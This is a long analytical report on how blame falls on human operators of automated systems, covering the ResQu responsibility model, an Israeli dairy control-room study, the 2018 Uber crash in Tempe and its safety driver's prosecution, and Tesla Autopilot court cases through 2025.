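The formula uses the alarm's output and the operator's action, but not whether either was right. Two operators who depart from the alarm equally often could both score 0.47, even if one does so only when the alarm is wrong and prevents every accident, while the other does so at random and causes several. An operator who ignored the alarm and tossed a coin would score 1, the maximum. One who always did the opposite of what the alarm indicated would score 0, because the alarm would still determine the action.

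Douer and Meyer avoid such absurd cases in their main application by assuming that the operator has some independent information and uses it as well as possible. In their example, a weapon classifies objects as targets or not, and a person makes the final decision. The operator's responsibility drops below 20% when the weapon is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and comes close to zero when it is more than three times as good. When the two are equally good, the operator's responsibility ranges from about 40% to 80%, with higher values when both are poor.

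These results support Elish's point that giving someone the final decision does not give them much influence. They also suggest that the operator's influence will shrink as the automation improves, even if the rules stay the same. A person in the loop and a person on the loop can receive the same score, since the operator in both decides whether the weapon fires. But the model leaves out time, so it gives the same score whether the operator has two seconds or an hour to decide, and it omits much of what psychologists know about the handoff problem.

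The score is also an average over many decisions, while blame concerns one accident. Douer and Meyer mention an older measure that applies to single events. It equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action made a difference to the outcome. An operator who follows a false alarm, when checking would have prevented the harm, scores 1 on that measure and may score 0 on theirs. Both scores can be correct, because the older measure concerns whether the operator could have changed this outcome, while theirs concerns how much the operator usually adds to the automation.

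A measure of blame would need to combine the two and account for what the operator knew. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) partly does this. It rates a person's action by comparing it with an alternative they could have taken, and uses probabilities to represent what each party knew about the possible outcomes.

### The dairy control room

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory has 30 milk containers, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports a full container as empty. If the operator believes the alert and flushes the container, the detergent ruins the milk.

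The operator can check an alert by walking to the container, climbing a ladder and looking inside, which takes about 15 minutes and costs the factory 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was true. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. But 99.975% of alerts are true, and the operators thought their own judgment of whether a container was empty was right about nine times in ten. So even when they suspect a false alert, the chance that the container is empty is 99.8%. Checking then has an expected cost of about 748 shekels, and flushing about 11. The best policy is therefore always to obey the alert, and an operator who does so has a responsibility of zero.

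The researchers then described three incidents to five people at the factory and asked how responsible the operator was for the loss.

- On a busy morning, the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor, who had filled that container half an hour earlier, was away on another task. The supervisor, the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker all held the operator fully responsible, or nearly so. A control-room operator gave him little responsibility.
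- The operator obeyed a false alert about a container that had been in use for some hours, and ruined 400 litres. The supervisor and the two senior managers now held him only partly responsible, while the production worker still held him fully responsible.
- The operator suspected a false alert and went to check. The alert was true, and the factory lost 15 minutes of production. The quality manager and the control-room operator thought he had little responsibility, but the other three still held him responsible for the delay.

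The supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker therefore held the operator responsible both for trusting the alert and for doubting it. Douer and colleagues compare this to the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. An earlier laboratory study by two of them, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), found that people's sense of their own responsibility rose and fell with the model's predictions, but that people assigned more responsibility to someone else in the same position.

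The managers argued that the operator should have consulted the supervisor, who knew that the container was nearly full. The model leaves out this option and compares only obeying the alert with climbing the ladder, though a phone call takes far less effort than the climb. But the containers send about 144 true alerts a day in total, and the expected loss from trusting any one alert is little more than one shekel. Calling a busy colleague each time would be a waste, and nothing in the first incident suggests that the operator had a reason to call about this alert. The control system could instead flag any "empty" alert that arrives soon after a refill, which would help every operator.

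The demonstration included only one person in each job, so it can't establish much, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. In particular, it can't show whether people blame operators out of habit or convenience. The supervisor had an interest in drawing attention away from his own absence, and the production worker had to clean up after such mistakes. The operator had an interest in excusing a colleague who did the same job.

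### Blame is not a fixed quantity

Blame, unlike the force of a crash, has no fixed total, so blaming the operator does not have to shield the company, although Elish's metaphor suggests that it does. Kiener borrows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's distinction between being fully responsible for something and being solely responsible for it. Several people can each be fully responsible for the same thing, so adding more wrongdoers does not make any of them less responsible.

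One objection is that people who cause a harm together each contribute only part of it. Kiener accepts that this could affect how responsible they are, but it is hard to say in which direction. Suppose two mistakes cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. If causing something means supplying the energy for it, each person contributed less than someone whose mistake would have been enough by itself. But each contributed all of it if causing means making a difference to whether the crash happens, since it would not have happened without them. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, doubts that the leading theories of causation can capture the differences that matter for moral judgment. This is a problem for Elish's assumption that responsibility should be proportional to control. It is also a reason not to treat an operator's ResQu score of 0.47 as a share of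 blame that leaves the other 0.53 to the designers.

The objection is correct about the blame people deserve, but it does not refute Elish, who is describing the blame they receive. That blame can be limited in practice, because a headline has room for only one or two culprits, a prosecutor has time for only so many cases, and a court that awards damages may divide a fixed sum between the defendants. Porter and colleagues observe that singling out frontline workers can obscure what others did earlier in a system's life. Whether it did so in a given accident is a question of fact. To show that the pilots of flight 447 shielded the companies, a critic would have to identify something that an investigator, prosecutor or reporter would have done sooner if the pilots had not been there to blame.

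### What an operator owes

A tougher objection is that operators agree to do the job. The factory pays the control-room worker to watch for faults, and other people rely on him to do it. He can't excuse himself by saying that the machine is nearly always right, because he is employed for the rare occasions when it is wrong. Kiener holds that someone who has a duty to guard against a harm and contributes to it must at least answer for what they did, even if they were not at fault.

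A low score in the ResQu model does not excuse an operator from this duty, because a careless operator can score zero as easily as a sensible one. Someone who approves every recommendation without reading it adds nothing to the automation, and neither does the dairy operator who obeys the alerts because that is the best policy. Telling them apart requires comparing each score with what a careful operator would have scored in the same job. If a careful operator would have scored 0.3 and this one scored zero, the low score is a sign of neglect. In the dairy, even the best possible operator would have scored zero, so more care would not have helped.

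The duty is therefore real, but it extends only as far as Porter and colleagues' tests for a fair task allow. Ruth owes the town her rounds and a report of any alarm that seems faulty, but not eight hours of close attention to a motionless gauge, because signing a job description does not make her capable of it. Nor did she agree to make up for a defect in the alarm that her employer never told her about.

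## The Uber crash in Tempe and the prosecution of its safety driver, 2018 to 2023

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver behind the wheel, to watch the road and take over if the automated system failed. She was looking at a phone. Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, and Vasquez is the only person prosecutors charged over the death.

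The crash is a hard case for Elish's concept because Vasquez broke a simple rule that she knew, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island misread confusing instruments.

### What the car did

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account. Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own sensors and software. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It was doing about 44 miles per hour when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

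| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
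| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

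The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature called "action suppression" held back the brakes for one second. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 0.71 g or a very abrupt increase in braking. Uber wanted to prevent violent stops for false alarms, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over. But the car did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow down gently. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

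Police found that the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 miles per hour in roughly 68 feet. It had slightly more than 70 feet left when the one-second pause began. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her even without the pause, but at a much lower speed.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Without driver input, its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked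 perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

### The safety driver's job

Uber told its operators to watch the road and the system while keeping their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, had no disciplinary record, and had received a performance award from Uber for the last quarter of 2017. She was driving the route for the 73rd time.

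When the safety driver started training, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record the system's behaviour on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017 Uber gave both tasks to one person. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording easier and that using one operator let it run more cars. The operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to spot hazards or object if the operator used a phone.

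Former staff describe the effects of working alone in Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said his colleagues were very uneasy about the change. Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photographs at work said they would never have done it with someone else in the car. One of them had designed the poster in Uber's garage that warned operators about phones. Both men had reason to excuse themselves, but the NTSB also thought a second person would have reminded the driver of their duties.

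Operators could drive for up to ten hours in total, with a compulsory break after four and a half hours. A camera in each car filmed them, but supervisors rarely checked the video unless someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's video. Even with so little checking, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and fired nine. According to Wired, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to put a second operator back in each car and run far fewer cars.

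### What Vasquez was looking at

The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads before the crash, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On the first lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her last look down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

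The console was out of the camera's view, but the video shows Vasquez taking a phone from a backpack and placing it there before the drive. The streaming service Hulu told police that her personal phone had been playing *The Voice*, a television talent show, from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to Uber's tablet. The tablet's data show that she did not touch it in the last 19 minutes.

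Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness on accidents, writes in *Death By Uber 4* that Vasquez said she was using the messaging app Slack for work. Hulu's records prove that the show was playing, but not how much of it she watched. Work messages would be a better excuse than a talent show, though her eyes would have been off the road either way. They would also raise the question of why Uber was messaging people who were supposed to watch the road.

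#### Whether an attentive driver would have stopped

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The car had come out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from where it hit her, with a clear view ahead. The estimate is cautious because the investigators subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop but didn't count the extra time a braking car takes to reach the same spot, which gives the driver about another second.

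Green argues that most drivers would have hit Herzberg anyway. She was wearing dark clothes, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and drivers don't expect a pedestrian to walk in front of them so far from a crosswalk. He argues that a safety driver would have been even slower to react after so many uneventful laps, and concludes that Vasquez's looking away did not affect the outcome.

Green is right to distrust the police's visibility test, in which an officer driving at 5 miles per hour spotted a colleague from 637 feet away, because the officer knew there was someone to look for. But his conclusion is too strong. NTSB investigators visited the road at the same time of night and found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her. A driver who noticed her late could still have slowed the car, and a slower impact might not have killed her. An attentive driver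 would probably have saved her life.

### The NTSB's probable cause

The NTSB named a single probable cause, which was that Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It then listed contributing factors:

- Uber assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and had no adequate measures against automation complacency, all because of its poor safety culture.
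- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine.
- Arizona's Department of Transportation did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

The report supports the first item in detail. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department or formal safety plan. It left safety to its head of operations, who had no experience managing it. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test if they kept a person in the car.

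Green is astonished that the NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and still named her as the cause. He suspects that investigators call the last event before a crash the "cause" and anything earlier a "contributing factor". He traces this convention to Jerome Lederer, who later objected to the label "pilot error". He adds that the NTSB applied it inconsistently, since Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure happened just as close to the impact. The NTSB did not list the software's failure as either a cause or a contributing factor.

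This criticism is largely right. The NTSB focused on Vasquez mainly because an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would probably have done the same. By that test, her inattention and Uber's decision to switch off the braking were both causes. Uber's whole plan did depend on Vasquez as the last safeguard, but that only describes the role Uber had given her.

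The NTSB states that it does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Its members did not want Vasquez to take all the blame. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, quoted in Wired, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. But the official finding lists the operator first, as the BEA's list of causes for flight 447 does, and many readers will not read past that.

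### From the police chief's remarks to the guilty plea

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that it would have been difficult to avoid the collision "in any kind of mode". She said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Moir later told *Wired* that she then received furious emails from people who accused her of blaming Herzberg for her own death.

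Other early coverage was harder on Uber and the state. Experts criticised Arizona's lax rules and called for a national halt to testing. According to Wired, attention shifted to Vasquez about three months later, when police released their files, including Hulu's records, and called the crash "entirely avoidable". A *Daily Mail* headline led with her criminal record, an unrelated conviction from 18 years earlier. The investigation itself produced the evidence against Vasquez, so this sequence does not fit Elish's expectation that operators are most exposed when the press covers an accident before investigators have settled who was at fault.

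Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days, and later with her parents and son. Three days after the crash, Uber's representatives told police and federal investigators that the system had detected Herzberg but that avoiding her was Vasquez's job. An Uber programme manager later phoned the detective on the case, worried that Vasquez would take too much of the blame and that Uber had ignored risks in its hurry to get cars on the road. Uber did pay for Vasquez's defence lawyer.

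#### The decision not to charge Uber

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, so they referred the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) explains. On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, announced in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons (Polk, 2019).

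Polk sent the question of other charges back to Maricopa County. She thought the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could or should have seen. She was right to ask this about Vasquez, but her letter does not show whether she asked similar questions about Uber. She wrote it eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture.

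#### The charge and the plea

In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide with a dangerous instrument, which carried four to eight years in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, explains that the offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

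Because of the plea, no jury decided whether Vasquez's conduct amounted to negligent homicide, or heard a full defence based on how Uber had designed her job. Arizona had taken a broader view of responsibility when Herzberg's daughter sued the state for negligence. Its lawyers argued that Uber was vicariously liable for its employee, and a court dismissed the suit. The state's two positions are consistent, because an employer can be liable for damages without having committed a crime, but the state blamed Uber only when its own money was at stake.

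### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests immediately after the crash. It resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The NTSB describes the main changes:

- Two operators ride in each car, and nobody spends more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat.
- A camera system sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor.
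- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stay on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency, and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority.
- The software remembers an object's movements when its classification changes and allows for people crossing away from crosswalks. It also brakes hard without the one-second pause, even if it can only soften a collision.
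- A separate safety department, under an experienced manager, has taken over training and operational safety.

In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had therefore fixed most of the known problems within nine months, including the radar conflict that had been its reason for switching off Volvo's braking. This suggests it could have fixed them before the crash if it had treated them as urgent. The low speed limit makes false alarms less dangerous, though, so removing the pause might have been riskier at 45 miles per hour.

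Regulators reacted less consistently. Pennsylvania officials said the crash had significantly influenced their new guidance on testing. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test there the same way Uber had.

### The case for blaming Vasquez

Vasquez's job required her to watch an uneventful road for hours, which people do badly however hard they try. She also had to keep from playing a television show on her phone, which she could have done easily by leaving the phone in her backpack. The show was already playing when the car reached public roads, so she cannot have turned to it out of boredom on that drive.

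Research on automation complacency helps Vasquez less than it first seems to. In experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people became complacent only when they had other work to do. Uber gave its operators a second task, the tablet, but Vasquez had no reason to use it in the last 19 minutes before the crash, and the task that competed for her attention was one she had brought with her.

She also knew why the rule existed. Uber had put her in the car because its software could fail, and the people of Tempe had not agreed to be part of the experiment. Arizona law forbids ordinary drivers to watch video while driving, and it would be odd to hold someone paid to protect the public from unfinished software to a lower standard. Flavio Beltran, one of the operators Uber fired over a photograph, told Wired that his lapse was not comparable to hers.

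The safety driver very probably meets Feinberg's test for blame, and Uber's faults do not excuse hers. Anyone who thinks Uber should have faced charges can consistently think she should have too.

### The case for blaming Uber

Vasquez could have kept her phone in her bag, but Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, mostly to watch cars that seldom needed help, and it could be almost certain that some of them would take their phones out. It could not predict who would give in to boredom or when, but it could plan for such lapses. Uber's own records of 18 violations showed that they would happen, as did the experience of its main rival. According to Wired, Google let employees test its cars on their commutes in 2013, with instructions to watch the road. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google ended the experiment within weeks.

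Knowing this, Uber made safety depend more on the operator's attention by switching off Volvo's emergency braking, programming its own system to wait for the operator in an emergency, and taking the second person out of the car. Each decision had a rationale, but together they meant that someone could die if the operator looked away for five seconds. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". Uber's managers made these decisions over months, with engineers to advise them and no time pressure except their own.

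Luck also affected what happened to Vasquez. Nine operators who broke the same rule got extra training. Vasquez was distracted for much longer than it takes to snap a photo, but she faced a homicide charge instead of retraining mostly because Herzberg happened to be in the road. If Herzberg had crossed a minute later, Uber would probably never have learned about the phone, because nobody was checking the video.

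Green goes further and argues that nobody should have charged Vasquez. He calls it "nonsense" that any human could watch the same monotonous road attentively for 73 laps. He is right, and this would be a complete defence for a driver whose mind had wandered, but it is a weak defence for a driver who had started playing a television show.

The stronger complaint is that Uber faced no charge. Its conduct looks at least as bad as that of Airbus and Air France, which the Paris court convicted for underestimating a known danger and leaving crews unprepared. French and Arizona law differ, and Polk may have had a sound legal reason not to charge Uber, such as the difficulty of proving a corporation's state of mind. But she did not publish her reasoning, so nobody can judge whether it was sound.

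Prosecuting Vasquez was therefore defensible, and the plea bargain was a reasonable outcome for her. She exposed people to a serious risk, and a conviction for endangerment reflects that without implying that she alone caused the death. Clearing Uber without an explanation is much harder to defend.

### How far the case meets the definition

The first criterion is that the operator had limited control. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone, to respond instantly. It isn't, and an alert 0.2 seconds before impact was useless. But her job was to be watching the road before any alert, and she had a clear view and a brake pedal. Her control was limited only in the sense that nobody can stay alert indefinitely, and that limit does not explain her use of the phone. The case would easily meet this criterion if she had been watching the road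 but, dulled by hours of monotony, had seen Herzberg too late.

The case partly meets the second criterion, that the blame exceeded Vasquez's control. The NTSB's probable cause statement overstates her part in the crash, and the *Daily Mail* used her past in its headline to make her look worse. Her sentence of three years' probation is harder to call excessive. Uber received too little blame, since it faced no charge, but that is a different error from giving Vasquez too much.

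The third criterion is that the blame shielded a system or an organisation. Uber escaped prosecution, but Polk cleared it about 18 months before Vasquez was indicted, so charging her cannot have protected the company. Her presence in the car may still have helped Uber, because if the driver's seat had been empty, prosecutors would have had only Uber and its staff to consider.

The crash damaged the technology's reputation. Uber laid off its operators in Tempe and abandoned a plan to launch a driverless taxi by the end of 2018. Investors still put $1 billion into the self-driving division the month after Polk's letter, valuing it at $7.25 billion. In 2020 Uber announced that it was selling the division to Aurora, a start-up, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

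## Drivers who supervise their own cars, in courts and new laws, 2016 to 2026

Uber gave its safety driver three weeks of training and paid her to watch the road. Most people who supervise a car's automation are ordinary motorists who bought the car and had no such training. When one of these cars crashes, the person in the driver's seat is the operator, and usually also the driver under the law.

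### Driving-automation levels and the legal driver

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5 and describes what the system and the person each do. Liability depends on local law, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Usual driver in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives | The person |
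| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest | The person |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and corrects the system | The person |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | May stop watching, but must take over when asked | Varies by country and state |
| 4 | Does all the driving in some conditions, and can stop safely without help | Nothing while the system drives | Varies, but often a company answers for the driving |
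| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing | As for Level 4 |

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for blame. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without needing help, but the driver must watch the road the whole time.

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. It combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida recorded SAE's expectation that a Level 2 driver "must still brake, accelerate, and steer just as if the system is not engaged". Taken literally, this would make the system redundant. In practice, the driver monitors the car while it steers, and people are bad at monitoring.

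### What Tesla advertised and what its manual required

Tesla told drivers in its owner's manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, to hold the wheel, and to be ready to act immediately. The car displayed some of these instructions on its screen each time a driver switched Autosteer on.

Tesla's publicity gave a different impression. The Florida court's order describes a commercial saying that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". In 2017 Elon Musk, the chief executive, told an audience that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. In April 2019 he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe, and compared drivers to elevator operators.

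Tesla also let drivers switch on Autopilot on two-lane county roads, even though it instructed them in the manual not to use Autosteer there. A driver who tries Autosteer on such a road and finds that it works has some reason to think the manual is overcautious.

After investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. It sent the recommendations to six carmakers, including Tesla, which did not respond. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, later concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to check that they were watching. It also called the name misleading.

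It is harder to show that publicity misled a particular driver. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. Even 7% is a lot of drivers to be wrong about whether they need to watch the road. Tesla has used the difficulty of proof against buyers suing over its "self-driving" claims. It argues that nothing shows that all of them saw the statement in question, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

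### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

On 29 December 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light on a local street at 74 miles per hour and hit another car. The crash killed the two people in that car, Alcazar Lopez and Nieves-Lopez. Kevin Aziz Riad, a driver for a limousine service, was at the wheel of the Tesla. A Tesla engineer later testified that nobody had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

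Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Aziz Riad in October 2021 with two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, which carried more than seven years in prison. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system. He pleaded not guilty, then changed his plea to no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt.

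In June 2023 a judge sentenced him to probation instead. The terms were two years of probation, 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service, 100 hours of community service and a hospital and morgue programme, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. That December, Fortune (2023) reported that he would also pay $23,000 in restitution.

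Experts saw the prosecution of Aziz Riad, a Tesla driver, as a warning to drivers who rely on systems like Autopilot, according to Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023). Ochoa, the widow of one victim, blamed both Aziz Riad and Tesla, and thought probation was too lenient.

The case for convicting him is strong. A car travelling at 74 mph on a city street is obviously going too fast, and anyone watching the road could have braked. But because of the plea, no jury heard how far Autopilot had encouraged him to stop watching. No jury heard a full defence of the safety driver in Tempe either.

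In the same month as the restitution, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to fix the system that was supposed to keep Autopilot drivers attentive. The recall followed a two-year federal investigation of Autopilot crashes, so convicting one driver had not stopped regulators from pursuing the manufacturer. The recall suggests that a full trial could have examined the monitoring system as well as the driver, though it doesn't show that weak monitoring caused this crash.

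### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing about 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

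The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alert or brake. McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about eleven seconds of driving at his speed.

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, and McGee settled with them separately. Tesla usually blamed the driver in such cases, and this had sometimes worked. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes an earlier trial in which the jury cleared the company after a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. Benavides was the first such case in which the victims were outside the car.

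#### The three alleged defects

The plaintiffs relied mainly on two expert witnesses, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings. They argued that Autopilot had three defects, and Tesla disputed each of them.

- **It worked on unsuitable roads.** The plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors already confined its own system, Super Cruise, to the roads it was designed for. Tesla replied that SAE's guidance left it to the driver to decide when and where to use a Level 2 system.
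- **It tolerated inattention.** Autopilot judged attention by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. After enough ignored warnings it shut off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, and often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into park. Moore thought a week's suspension would have prevented the crash. Tesla said other Level 2 systems in 2019 checked attention in the same way, and that nobody could know whether a suspension would have been running that day.
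- **It did not brake or sound an alert.** Tesla answered that it had designed the emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one, and that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped.

The second argument is the best of the three. Tesla's records showed that McGee kept ignoring the warnings, much as Uber's showed that its safety drivers kept using their phones. He ignored enough warnings to be locked out of Autopilot about once per commute, so a week's ban each time would have kept it off for most of his driving. The first argument is strong too, since Tesla could have fixed the problem by making the software follow the manual. The third is weaker because a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will also brake for things that pose no danger.

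#### Whether McGee was the only cause

Tesla's best argument was about causation. Other drivers ran the same stop sign without Autopilot, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed in any car. Cummings had no study showing that drivers using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. Both sides also accepted that in the last five seconds before the crash, McGee was better able than Tesla to prevent it.

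There is evidence that McGee relied on the car. He knew that it would not stop for stop signs and that driving safely was his job, but he testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked car. He thought he had seen online videos about the car, including one of people driving without using their hands. He said Musk's claims had not affected his decision to buy it.

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, but sent the claims of defective design and inadequate warning to a jury. She held that an accident can have several legal causes, and that McGee's admission that he had driven badly did not make him solely responsible. She also said a jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit (Fortune, 2025).

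Sixty years earlier, the Maryland judge in the compass case had reasoned the opposite way and cleared a designer who had warned of the danger. Tesla had also warned its drivers, but the plaintiffs in Florida could argue that a manufacturer must guard against carelessness it can foresee.

Under one of Florida's tests, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, including when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The test resembles the strict liability that Elish and Hwang proposed in 2015 for makers of driverless cars.

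#### The verdict

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) reports that the jurors valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed only its share, about $19.5 million and $23.1 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

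Hanson Bridgett doubts that the punitive award was excessive for a company worth around a trillion dollars. It comes to 0.02% of that value. (The firm's own percentage is a hundred times too small.)

Each percentage point of fault that the jury assigned to McGee instead of Tesla saved Tesla $1.29 million in compensatory damages, so the company had a financial reason to make the driver look worse. However, the jury awarded punitive damages for Tesla's own conduct and did not divide them between Tesla and McGee.

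#### The motions and the appeal

Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the accident was "entirely the doing" of a reckless driver, that he kept his foot on the accelerator throughout, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers prejudiced the jury with Musk's predictions about future cars. The complaint about Musk had some basis, since Hanson Bridgett reports that the court criticised the plaintiffs for quoting him out of context.

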